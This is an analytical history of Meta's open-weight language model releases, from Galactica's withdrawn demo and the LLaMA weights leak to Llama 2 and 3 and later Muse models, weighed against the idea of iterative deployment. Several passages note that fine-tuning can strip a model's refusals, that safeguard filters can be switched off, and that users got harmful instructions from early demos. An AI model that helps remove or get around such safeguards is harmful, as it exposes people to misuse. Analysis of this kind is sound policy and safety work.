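# Meta's release of AI model weights, from Galactica to Llama 4 and after

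## Open weights, hosted models and iterative deployment

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, let outsiders download most of the large language models it released between 2022 and 2025. These programs learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software or hold a conversation. Meta released its best-known family of models, Llama, between February 2023 and April 2025. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally kept tight control of their most advanced models and the machines that ran them. In April 2026 Meta did the same with a new model, Muse Spark. In October it published a version of Muse Spark for download, but kept a newer model, Muse Wonder, on its own servers.

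Whether a company should release its model weights depends partly on safety. One influential view, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, is that developers make AI safer by releasing it early and in steps, and learning from the results. OpenAI has done this mainly with models that stay on its own servers. Meta's record is the best available test of how much of this approach still works when anyone can have a copy of the model.

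### What a download contains

A trained model consists of a fairly short program, which sets the order of the arithmetic, and a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out close to random. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After trillions of fragments, the weights contain whatever the model has learned, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests. To produce an answer, a computer runs the user's text through the weights to get a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

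A very large model can still run on computers that fit in a home. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one fragment of text. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each fragment through only a few of the model's many parts. Meta ran the model on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,024 in total. Weights are commonly stored at two bytes each, which would make the file 1,632 gigabytes, too large to fit. The desktop version must therefore round its weights to about a byte each or less, which usually reduces accuracy slightly. At one byte per weight, the whole file takes 816 gigabytes and the active parameters take 42. Apple's chip reads 1.2 terabytes a second, enough to go through those 42 gigabytes about 28 times, so two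 machines working in turn could produce at most about 28 fragments a second, which is still faster than most people read.

Someone who has the file can run the model without an account or an internet connection for as long as the hardware lasts. They can also copy it and look inside it while it runs, which researchers need to do to study how it reaches an answer. And they can change it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data to alter the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for both on the day Meta published the weights. PyTorch is free software that many developers use to build and train models. The result of fine-tuning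 is a derivative model, which its maker can also pass on.

Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and other people can use the same technique to train it to comply. Many safeguards are programs separate from the weights that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and a person running a private copy can leave them off. OpenAI, which has published far fewer weights than Meta, has written that developers should consider, before sharing weights, how a malicious party might modify the model.

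Developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. For this reason the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, distinguishes open weights from open-source AI. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI requires the code, enough detail about the data for others to create a similar system, and freedom to use the system for any purpose. Meta has called Llama open source, but by the Initiative's definitions it was an open-weight model.

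### What the developer of a hosted model keeps

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's or a partner's computers, and users send text and receive answers over the internet. The developer can log both and tie them to an account. It can also swap in new weights or a stricter filter, which all users get with their next request. If the problem is serious enough, it can cut off one abusive customer or shut the model down for everyone. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI gave this control as a reason for selling access through its own services, because it could monitor misuse, act on it, and build protections based on what people actually did rather than on theories of what they might do.

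Logs are useful only if somebody reads them, and a developer can host a model badly. A developer can also release a model's weights and host the model itself. From April 2024 Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, ran on Llama 3, so Meta could observe one very large group of Llama users but not the people who ran private copies. Other companies can host an open-weight model too. Seven, including Together AI and Baseten, offered Muse Spark Open over the internet from the first day. Their customers are using a hosted model, but those companies, not Meta, have the logs and can shut the service off.

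### Forms of access

Between total secrecy and a free download there are several intermediate arrangements, and Meta has used nearly all of them. In order of the control that the developer gives up:

- Closed. Only the developer's staff and invited testers use the model. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, with about two trillion parameters, in April 2025 and never released it.
- Demo. Anyone can try the model on a web page, usually for a limited range of tasks, and the developer can take the page down. Galactica, a model for scientific text, had one in November 2022.
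- Hosted interface. People use the model through an app, or through a programming interface (API) that lets them build it into their own software. Muse Spark began as a free assistant with an API for selected partners only, which in the view of Fortune (2026) made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.
- Weights for approved applicants. The developer checks who is asking before it sends the file. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the first of the Llama models, case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry.
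- Weights under a conditional licence. Anyone who accepts the developer's terms may download the file, and the terms restrict some uses or users. Llama 2 and its successors came with Meta's community licence. Muse Spark Open has a newer one, the Muse Model License, which lets many developers use the model without paying but sets some commercial terms.
- Weights under a standard open-source licence. The developer gives up nearly all legal control as well. Meta released the small model Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a licence that programmers have used for ordinary software for two decades. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new models, welcomed the change: Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the licence "clean" and the old Llama licences "janky".

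A developer can undo any step up to and including a hosted interface, but it cannot undo the release of weights. Anyone with the file can technically do the same things to it, whether they got it by application, under Meta's terms or under Apache 2.0. Approval and licences affect who gets the file first and what they may lawfully do with it. They can still matter a good deal to a large company with lawyers, but probably much less to an anonymous user.

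A developer can also move one model along this list over time. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights in early August 2026 and promised five days later to open them. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, interpreted this reversal as a strategy for getting Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta does not control. Meta released the weights on 15 October. It therefore had about ten weeks of hosted use to learn from before it gave up control of the model, and it did some further safety training to prepare the open version.

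### Iterative deployment and its three promises

The fullest statement of the idea is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect advanced AI to arrive in one sudden jump, so it made sense to treat each existing model with more caution than its abilities seemed to warrant. For that reason, it at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, each offering lessons about the next. It gives three reasons for iterative deployment: the company learns more about safety and misuse, society gets time to adjust, and people can start to benefit from AI.

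The case for iterative deployment depends largely on progress being gradual. If each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, today's accidents resemble later ones and let developers prepare for them with less harm. If a model jumps ahead, that experience may have prepared them for the wrong problems, and OpenAI described lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, argued instead that the post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That burden of proof is easier to defend for a hosted model, which the company can withdraw if the evidence emerges after release.

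Iterative deployment bundles together three promises, and a release can keep one while breaking another.

A developer that hosts its model can observe how people use it. OpenAI argued in 2023 that laboratory testing has limits because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. The developer of a hosted model can look for the uses it didn't predict in its logs. A developer that has given away the weights sees only what people choose to show, such as derivative models on Hugging Face (the main website for sharing them), research papers, bug reports and newspaper stories. Meta closed its announcement of Muse Spark Open by inviting users to share on a forum what they had built, but people with something to hide will not accept. On the other hand, outsiders with the weights can run experiments that no hosted service would allow, and publish the results. Meta has this in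 mind when it describes open-weight releases as part of how safety work advances across the field.

OpenAI's posts contain two versions of the promise that the developer will correct faults. In the first, the company keeps improving the protections on a model that people are already using. In the second, real-world use guides research on safety measures for the next generation. A developer that publishes weights can still do the second. The first is much harder, because releasing a repaired version doesn't change the copies people already have, and whether anything can make up for that is disputed. At the least, developers have to do more of the safety work before release.

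OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for deploying less powerful versions of the technology first, so that people, policymakers and institutions have time to understand what is happening, adjust the economy and put regulation in place. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. This gradual adaptation doesn't require the developer to log use or be able to shut the model off. Open weights may support it as well as a hosted model does, or better, because more people can examine the model. OpenAI listed open-sourcing models alongside its API as ways to spread the use of AI. Each step does have to be small, however. OpenAI reserved the right to change its plans if the dangers of deployment began to outweigh the benefits. A company that publishes weights can make the same decision about its next model, but it cannot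 recall weights it has already released.

OpenAI made these promises and Meta did not, so they serve here as an outside yardstick for Meta's releases.

### Meta's releases, November 2022 to October 2026

The table covers Meta's main language models. Most of the 2026 dates come from announcements by Meta and Hugging Face: Meta (2026) for Muse Spark, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* for its first update, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) for the small open model, and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) for the newest closed one. The date for Muse Spark 1.3 is the publication date of a news report, Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Sizes are total parameters and are given only for models with downloadable weights.

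| Date | Model | Form of access | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022 | Galactica | Public demo; weights under a non-commercial licence | 120 billion |
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights for approved applicants | 65 billion |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights, community licence | 70 billion |
| 24 August 2023 | Code Llama | Weights, community licence | 34 billion |
| 29 January 2024 | Code Llama 70B | Weights, community licence | 70 billion |
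| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | Weights, community licence | 70 billion |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Weights, community licence | 405 billion |
| 25 September 2024 | Llama 3.2 | Weights, community licence | 90 billion |
| December 2024 | Llama 3.3 | Weights, community licence | 70 billion |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Weights, community licence | 400 billion (17 billion active) |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Hosted; API for selected users | – |
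| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Hosted; API in public preview | – |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Hosted | – |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights, Apache 2.0 | 30 billion |
| By 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Hosted | – |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Hosted; API | – |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights, Muse Model License | 816 billion (42 billion active) |

### Kinds of evidence

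The evidence on these releases varies widely in quality. Meta's announcements and licences are reliable on what it released, when and on what terms, but much less reliable on why. Tests before release measure how the unaltered model behaves when testers use it. Experiments in which researchers strip out a model's safeguards show that this is possible and what it costs, but not how often people do it. Documented cases of misuse are real, but nobody can count the ones that happened on private machines, so a short list of incidents is weak evidence of safety. Comparisons with the strongest models of the day help show how much any one release added to what people could already get elsewhere.

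## Galactica's public demo and its removal after three days

On 15 November 2022 Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, and offered the weights for download. It closed the demo two days later but left the weights up. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* noted that Meta had already had trouble with two other language models that year. Meta's researchers had acknowledged that OPT-175B had a "high propensity" for racism and bias, and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with a public demo in August, had produced offensive and untrue statements.

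### A model trained on scientific papers

Papers with Code, a small team at Meta AI, built Galactica. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) argued that scientists could no longer keep up with the literature, and that search engines were of limited help because they point to summaries that people still have to write. The paper proposed that a language model could hold the literature in its weights and write the summaries itself. The team trained five models, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) counts six, but the team's paper and download page both list five.

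Galactica was trained mostly on scientific papers, while most language models of the time were trained on whatever text was available on the web. Papers supplied 83% of its 106 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. The corpus was small (GPT-3's had at least 300 billion tokens), so the team trained the models on it about four times over. The largest model did well for its size, solving 20.4% of the problems in MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Google's PaLM, which had 4.5 times as many parameters, solved 8.8%. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on text with mathematical formulas, solved 33.6%.

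Galactica was much worse at telling true statements from false ones. Meta had measured and published this main fault before the public encountered it. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT-175B. Taylor and colleagues took this result as a sign that bad training data was not the only cause, and wrote that any production use would need some way of verifying the output.

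The invented references that users soon complained about follow fairly directly from Galactica's design. In the training text, the team put markers around every citation and wrote the cited paper's title and first author between them. When Galactica reaches a point where a citation would normally come, it produces a title the way it produces any other text, one likely fragment after another, without looking anything up. The team had also tried giving each paper a code before settling on titles. Titles made the predicted citations more accurate overall, but made the smaller models more likely to invent papers.

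### Two days online

Papers with Code announced on Twitter that Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve mathematics problems, and write encyclopedia articles and scientific code. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Galactica would take a typed text and "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The website's warnings included one, in capital letters, never to follow a language model's advice without verification, according to CNET's *Meta Trained AI on 48M Science Papers* (2022).

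Failures appeared within hours. When a user asked whether vaccines cause autism, Galactica answered no, then yes, then no again. CNET's reporter got lecture notes on bone biology that would have failed a college course, with references that seemed to be made up. In *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, Greene (2022) described getting articles on the benefits of suicide, antisemitism and eating crushed glass, which Galactica recommended as a source of "dietary silicon". Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled* reported that another user posted an answer claiming that Black people have no language of their own.

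Scientists worried at least as much about errors that only a specialist would notice. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about subjects he knew and wrote that the answers were always "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, reports the same problem in their own fields, where Galactica used the right vocabulary but mixed up related algorithms. An automatic filter was probably why the site returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", all areas of legitimate research, but it did not stop Galactica from producing an article in praise of suicide.

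Nobody published a count of good and bad answers, and people posted the worst ones, but Galactica could do better. On the blog of Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, one reader posted a largely correct article that Galactica had written on word embeddings, a standard technique in language processing.

LeCun told Greene to read the section on toxicity and bias in the team's paper. Galactica scored better than its rivals in the tests reported there. In one test, the researchers gave each model the openings of 5,000 texts, had it continue each opening 25 times for 20 tokens, and scored the results for toxicity with a classifier. Galactica's continuations were much less toxic than those of the other models. But 20 tokens is about a sentence, and the test didn't include requests for whole articles on a hateful premise, so its results don't conflict with Greene's accurate account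 of what the website produced.

Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. In a statement, it thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused" the demo. LeCun was less gracious: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also compared Galactica to a driving assistant in a car (The Decoder, 2022), meaning that it should help scientists write without replacing their judgement. That is a reasonable use for an expert who can catch the mistakes, but Meta had advertised much more.

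LeCun gave a fuller account in the comments under Gelman's post, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022). He wrote that the team was so distraught that it decided to remove the demo, without instruction from Meta's publicity staff or the managers of FAIR, Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research. He said the demo had existed so that people could "try it out, find weaknesses, and give feedback", and he complained about critics who had prompted it about antisemitism and crushed glass. Gelman replied that those prompts were legitimate examples of trying it out and finding weaknesses. Gelman had the stronger argument, because a developer who wants to learn how the public will use a model needs to see hostile use too.

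### The weights stayed available

Meta added in its statement that the models remained available to researchers, though in practice anyone could download them. Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the download page for the largest model, lists the weights under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets people copy and adapt a work for non-commercial purposes. The accompanying code had the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Model API for GALACTICA*. Hugging Face was still offering the largest model years later. Its page includes instructions for Docker Model Runner, a tool from 2025, and shows 701 downloads in a month.

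Public demos of Galactica continued after Meta closed its website. The blogger who runs AI Weirdness, which covers the odd things AI systems do, missed Meta's version and experimented with one on Hugging Face that used the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Closing the demo probably put off casual users. The largest model takes up 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the team designed it to run on a single server of Nvidia A100 chips, which few people own. A student who wanted a quick essay would have given up, but someone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers could have rented the server and presumably would have avoided the website's filter.

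Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, worried that a more advanced Galactica might help someone make chemical weapons or bombs. He told CNET that Meta should add filters against such misuse and that researchers should test their models for these hazards before release. Of the two measures, only testing helps much when a model's weights can be downloaded.

Meta also learned less about how people used Galactica after it closed the demo, because the weights remained available and Meta could not observe their use as it had the demo's.

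### What the team said a year later

In November 2023, Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, looked back on the launch in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced. The team had eight people, about a tenth the size of other teams building language models at the time. Taylor wrote that under that workload they "lost situational awareness" and released a demo of a base model without checks. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained further in how to respond to people or when to refuse. Given the title of an encyclopedia article on the benefits of eating glass, it will most likely write an article that lists benefits.

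Taylor also said the team had wanted the demo partly to find out what scientific questions people would ask a language model. Those questions would have helped the team fine-tune later versions. This is what learning from use means in iterative deployment. But Taylor said journalists questioned Galactica outside its domain, and two days of that would tell the team little about what a working chemist might ask.

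Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had "probably misjudged" people's expectations. She said Galactica was a research project, but people had treated it as a product that would write their papers for them. Meta had taken the demo down to avoid misleading anyone into using it that way. Meta had also released the model without a guide to responsible use, which it had since learned to provide. Pineau called the release low-key, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's promise of a paper with references, formulas and everything.

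Most of these lessons are about how to present a model. Taylor said the team had known what the criticisms would be, and the paper had already reported the low score for truthfulness. According to LeCun, FAIR was surprised by how violently people reacted to the idea that Galactica would cause a flood of scientific misinformation. Meta could hardly have learned that in a laboratory, but a smaller trial might have taught it more about the model. Omar Sanseviero of Hugging Face, posting as osanseviero (2022), praised Meta for publishing both the weights and a demo. But he noted that the demo made its output look like real papers and gave users no way to flag errors, so they had to complain on Twitter.

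### Why ChatGPT had a better reception

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 13 days after Meta closed the demo. ChatGPT also produced fluent but false statements, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. It still reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat.

Pineau said that Galactica made things up less than other models did because of its scientific training data. The team's paper supports this only in part. Its comparison on TruthfulQA covered OPT-175B and BLOOM, another open-weight model, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. Without a direct comparison with ChatGPT, lower accuracy remains an unproven explanation for Galactica's reception.

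The difference in training is a more convincing explanation. OpenAI had used human ratings of answers to train ChatGPT to hold a conversation and refuse some harmful requests. Users could get around the refusals with effort, whereas Greene could get an article praising suicide from Galactica more or less by asking for one. The difference in training explains Galactica's offensive articles better than it explains its scientific errors, since ChatGPT also made scientific errors.

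Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning to a large online audience, attributed part of the reaction to distrust of Meta. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, he pointed out that Stability AI, a much less known company, had released the image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and faced little criticism. LeCun also believed that some people objected to anything connected with Meta. Distrust of Meta may well explain the tone of the criticism, but Black and the researchers in The Conversation reported specific mistakes in subjects they knew, and those would have been mistakes whichever company had made the model. Stable Diffusion is also an imperfect comparison because people don't rely on generated images to summarize scientific literature.

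Both companies gave warnings, so the difference probably has more to do with what they promised. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, told CNET that the root of the problem was presenting Galactica as a place to get facts. People could enjoy a chatbot that was often wrong and use it for letters or jokes, but a scientific reference tool that is often wrong fails at its main job. Galactica's first users also included the people best able to notice its errors.

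OpenAI also kept ChatGPT online, which gave users months to find out what it was good for and OpenAI time to improve it. Galactica's demo was online for two days, and many of the people who tried it were trying to break it.

Ng would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the public demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. Meta initially limited access to its next big language model, LLaMA. When someone asked why researchers had to fill in a form to get it, LeCun blamed the "vitriol" over Galactica.

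## LLaMA's release to approved researchers and the leak of its weights

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, three months after it closed Galactica's demo. This time it offered no demo, and researchers had to apply for the weights. About a week later the weights appeared on a public message board, apparently because an approved applicant had shared them.

### A small model trained for longer

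LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had worked out how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and recommended about 200 billion tokens of text for a model with 10 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, objected that this ignores the cost of running the model, which recurs with every answer and rises with the number of parameters. A small model trained on far more text than DeepMind advised may cost more to train to a given standard, but it is cheaper to run. Meta trained the two smaller models on a trillion tokens each and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion.

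The 13-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 46.9% to GPT-3's 43.9%. Meta also called the 65-billion-parameter version competitive with the best models of the day, but on MMLU it scored 63.4%, behind DeepMind's Chinchilla at 67.5% and Google's PaLM at 69.3%. Touvron and colleagues suspected that it had been trained on too few books and academic papers. They had used only publicly available data, so that the data would not prevent an open release. Two-thirds of it came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

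Small models were also easier to run for anyone who got hold of a copy. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 would take 350 gigabytes, so few people could have used its weights if they had leaked. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA takes 26 gigabytes and ran on a single Nvidia V100 chip. The smallest LLaMA takes about 13 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reproduced a 4 March post by a user who had already loaded it and was trying out prompts.

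### The application form

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, and promised to judge them case by case. The models' licence allowed only non-commercial use. Meta said these terms were meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". LeCun caused confusion by posting that the models were under GPL v3, an open-source licence that permits commercial use, when GPL v3 covered only the code for running them.

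LeCun blamed the application form on the reaction to Galactica, but Meta's lawyers may also have influenced the decision to use one. According to The New York Times (2023), the legal and policy teams pushed back when the Paris researchers who had built the model, then named Genesis, asked to release it as open source. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that open-source AI could attract regulators who were already pursuing the company. Zuckerberg wanted to release something quickly after ChatGPT's success, and Genesis was nearly ready. An application form would have been a natural compromise, although the newspaper did not describe it as one.

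Meta released the model to 4,000 outside researchers and soon received more than 100,000 requests for access. It is unclear how carefully Meta vetted applicants. The Decoder cited numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta had granted access without asking much. Stricter vetting would probably only have delayed a leak, because every approved researcher received a complete copy. If each of 4,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the file on, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 98%.

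### How the weights got out

A user called "llamanon" posted the link on the technology board of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date it to Friday, 3 March. The link was for a torrent, a method of sharing in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. Somebody then proposed on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA that Meta add the torrent to its instructions to save bandwidth.

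Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described using the torrent in an interview with The Verge on 6 March and posted the transcript under the name shawwn. He started the download, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, which still worked. Presser could use it to download all four LLaMA models from Meta's servers in under 20 minutes, at 220 megabytes a second, and he explained on Twitter how to do the same.

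Meta shut off the link within two hours. At about two in the morning, Presser copied everything to Cloudflare, a hosting company whose storage service didn't charge for downloads. The copying took 90 minutes. More than 140,000 people saw his announcement, and he assumed that thousands downloaded the model. He also thought Meta could identify the leaker by matching the link against its records.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice, it acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and said its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not give up open research.

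On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to take down copies of LLaMA that users had uploaded, and Hugging Face complied. The notice, which Vice attributed to GitHub, called the upload "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a script that downloaded LLaMA from a mirror, and GitHub removed the script the next day. These requests made the weights harder to find on respectable websites and showed companies that Meta might enforce its licence. They did not affect the torrents or the copies people already had.

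### llama.cpp and Alpaca

At first, many people who tried LLaMA thought it was bad. Presser traced the problem to Meta's sample code, which picked each next fragment of text too randomly and did nothing to discourage repetition, so the model kept repeating itself. After he changed the settings, he found the output close to GPT-3's, and the model wrote a full autobiography of Data, the android in Star Trek. Within days, outsiders had shown that the model was more capable than it looked with Meta's settings, and Meta could learn this from public posts without any usage logs.

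On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a software developer, published llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. To save memory, it can also round the weights to four bits each, which shrinks the 7-billion-parameter model from about 13 gigabytes to 3.4. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* gives a day-by-day account of how people then got the model working on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and on Pixel phones. By 14 March an older Pixel 5 was producing about one token a second.

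LLaMA, like Galactica, was a base model. In mid-March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models trained it to follow instructions. In *Alpaca*, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, which they had produced with an OpenAI model. In a preliminary evaluation on single requests, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's commercial models. Futurism reported that the examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100.

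The training took three hours on eight A100 chips, or 24 chip-hours. Meta had used 82,432 chip-hours to train the 7-billion-parameter model, about 3,400 times as many, so anyone with the weights started with nearly all of the computation already done.

Stanford also put a demo of Alpaca online. Moussa Doumbouya, a researcher there, got it to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught and to write in support of Hitler's views. According to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, Doumbouya told colleagues that distributing the technology was like leaving "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". Stanford closed the demo on 21 March, about a week after launch. Taori and colleagues cited hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Tatsunori Hashimoto, the professor in charge, told the Times that the team had become increasingly worried about misuse.

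As with Galactica, access continued after the demo closed. Stanford left the code online. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the Stanford graduate Eric J. Wang had made a spinoff, Alpaca-LoRA, with its own live demo on Hugging Face. According to its GitHub page, Alpaca-LoRA could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi.

### The senators' letter

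On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, because the weights had so little protection. They added that Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They accepted that open models can help researchers find and fix faults and can keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they argued that, at least for now, a developer can update and control a centralised model more effectively than an open one when people abuse it.

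Their main example was a request to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused, and LLaMA wrote it. The models responded differently because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, and Meta had not trained LLaMA to do so.

The charge that Meta had not assessed the risk is partly right. Touvron and colleagues tested the model for toxic language, social bias and false statements, and admitted that these tests were not enough to understand the risks. They reported no tests of whether it would help with fraud or malware, two of the dangers the senators named. But the New York Times's later account of the lawyers' warnings shows that Meta's executives argued about misuse before the release and went ahead despite foreseeing much of what the senators complained of.

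The letter contained nine questions, to be answered by 15 June. The senators wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop the weights from spreading, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to release. They also asked whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted environment on its own computers. Either would have made a leak much less likely, but would have taken away some of the freedom to examine and alter the model that made LLaMA useful to researchers.

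Meta does not appear to have published a reply. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment and, at a company meeting that week, reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach to AI research".

### Critics and defenders of the release

Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. He had a point about the licence, which would stop a law-abiding company from building a product on LLaMA but would not deter a fraudster. However, he underestimated how many hobbyists would ignore it too.

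Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more generally that because nobody knew everything these models could do, each widely distributed model added to the chance that somebody would find a dangerous ability after it was too late to recall the copies. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, expected trouble much sooner, predicting a wave of personalised spam and phishing. He called the release a terrible idea.

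The early record gives little support to Ladish's prediction. Three months after the leak, the only use of LLaMA on unsuspecting people that the senators could cite was by men automating their Tinder conversations. There may have been other cases, since a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it, and reports of more serious misuse of Llama models came later. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a large anti-spam system and now ran the AI company Together, told VentureBeat that spammers wouldn't bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. His argument is persuasive for bulk spam, but less so for scams that depend on long personal conversations.

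LeCun answered that people could already write disinformation and hate speech, and that social networks could stop it from spreading. Moderation works, at best, for public posts on services like Facebook. Presser thought the benefits would exceed the harms by at least ten to one, but he also imagined a model that phoned grandmothers all day to trick them out of their bank details, and social network moderators would not see those calls.

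Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, argued that withholding LLaMA would not have made much difference to how fast such models spread. He told VentureBeat that LLaMA was less capable than the largest closed models and not dramatically bigger than the best earlier open one, GPT-NeoX, which had 20 billion parameters. By June, a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had also released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better.

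If Manning was right, however, LLaMA also deserves less credit for the research that followed, because Falcon or a similar model would have supported the same work a few months later. A defender can argue that LLaMA set off a burst of innovation or that it hardly mattered, but each argument weakens the other.

The leak deserves even less of the credit. Meta's form was meant for researchers like those at Stanford, so they could probably have built Alpaca without the 4chan leak. The leak mattered more for llama.cpp. Gerganov could have written it for approved researchers alone, but most of the people who ran LLaMA on laptops and phones that March had no approval from Meta and could not have run it without the leak.

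## Llama 2 and Llama 3, released to anyone who accepted a licence

Meta had chosen who could have LLaMA's weights, but they leaked. Less than five months later, on 18 July 2023, it released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its community licence, including businesses, which could now build products on the model. Meta (2023) cited the huge demand for LLaMA as a reason. People could also use Llama 2 without downloading it. Microsoft, Meta's "preferred partner", offered it on its Azure cloud service the same day, and Amazon and Hugging Face offered it on their own services. Azure customers could first test the model on their own data (Microsoft, 2023).

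Meta kept to this arrangement through four more main releases in the next 17 months.

| Release | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Training text, in tokens | Longest input, in tokens | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | 2 trillion | 4,096 | Commercial use; chat versions |
| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | Over 15 trillion | 8,192 | Much more training; fewer needless refusals |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | 15.6 trillion (largest model) | 128,000 | A model close to the frontier; eight languages |
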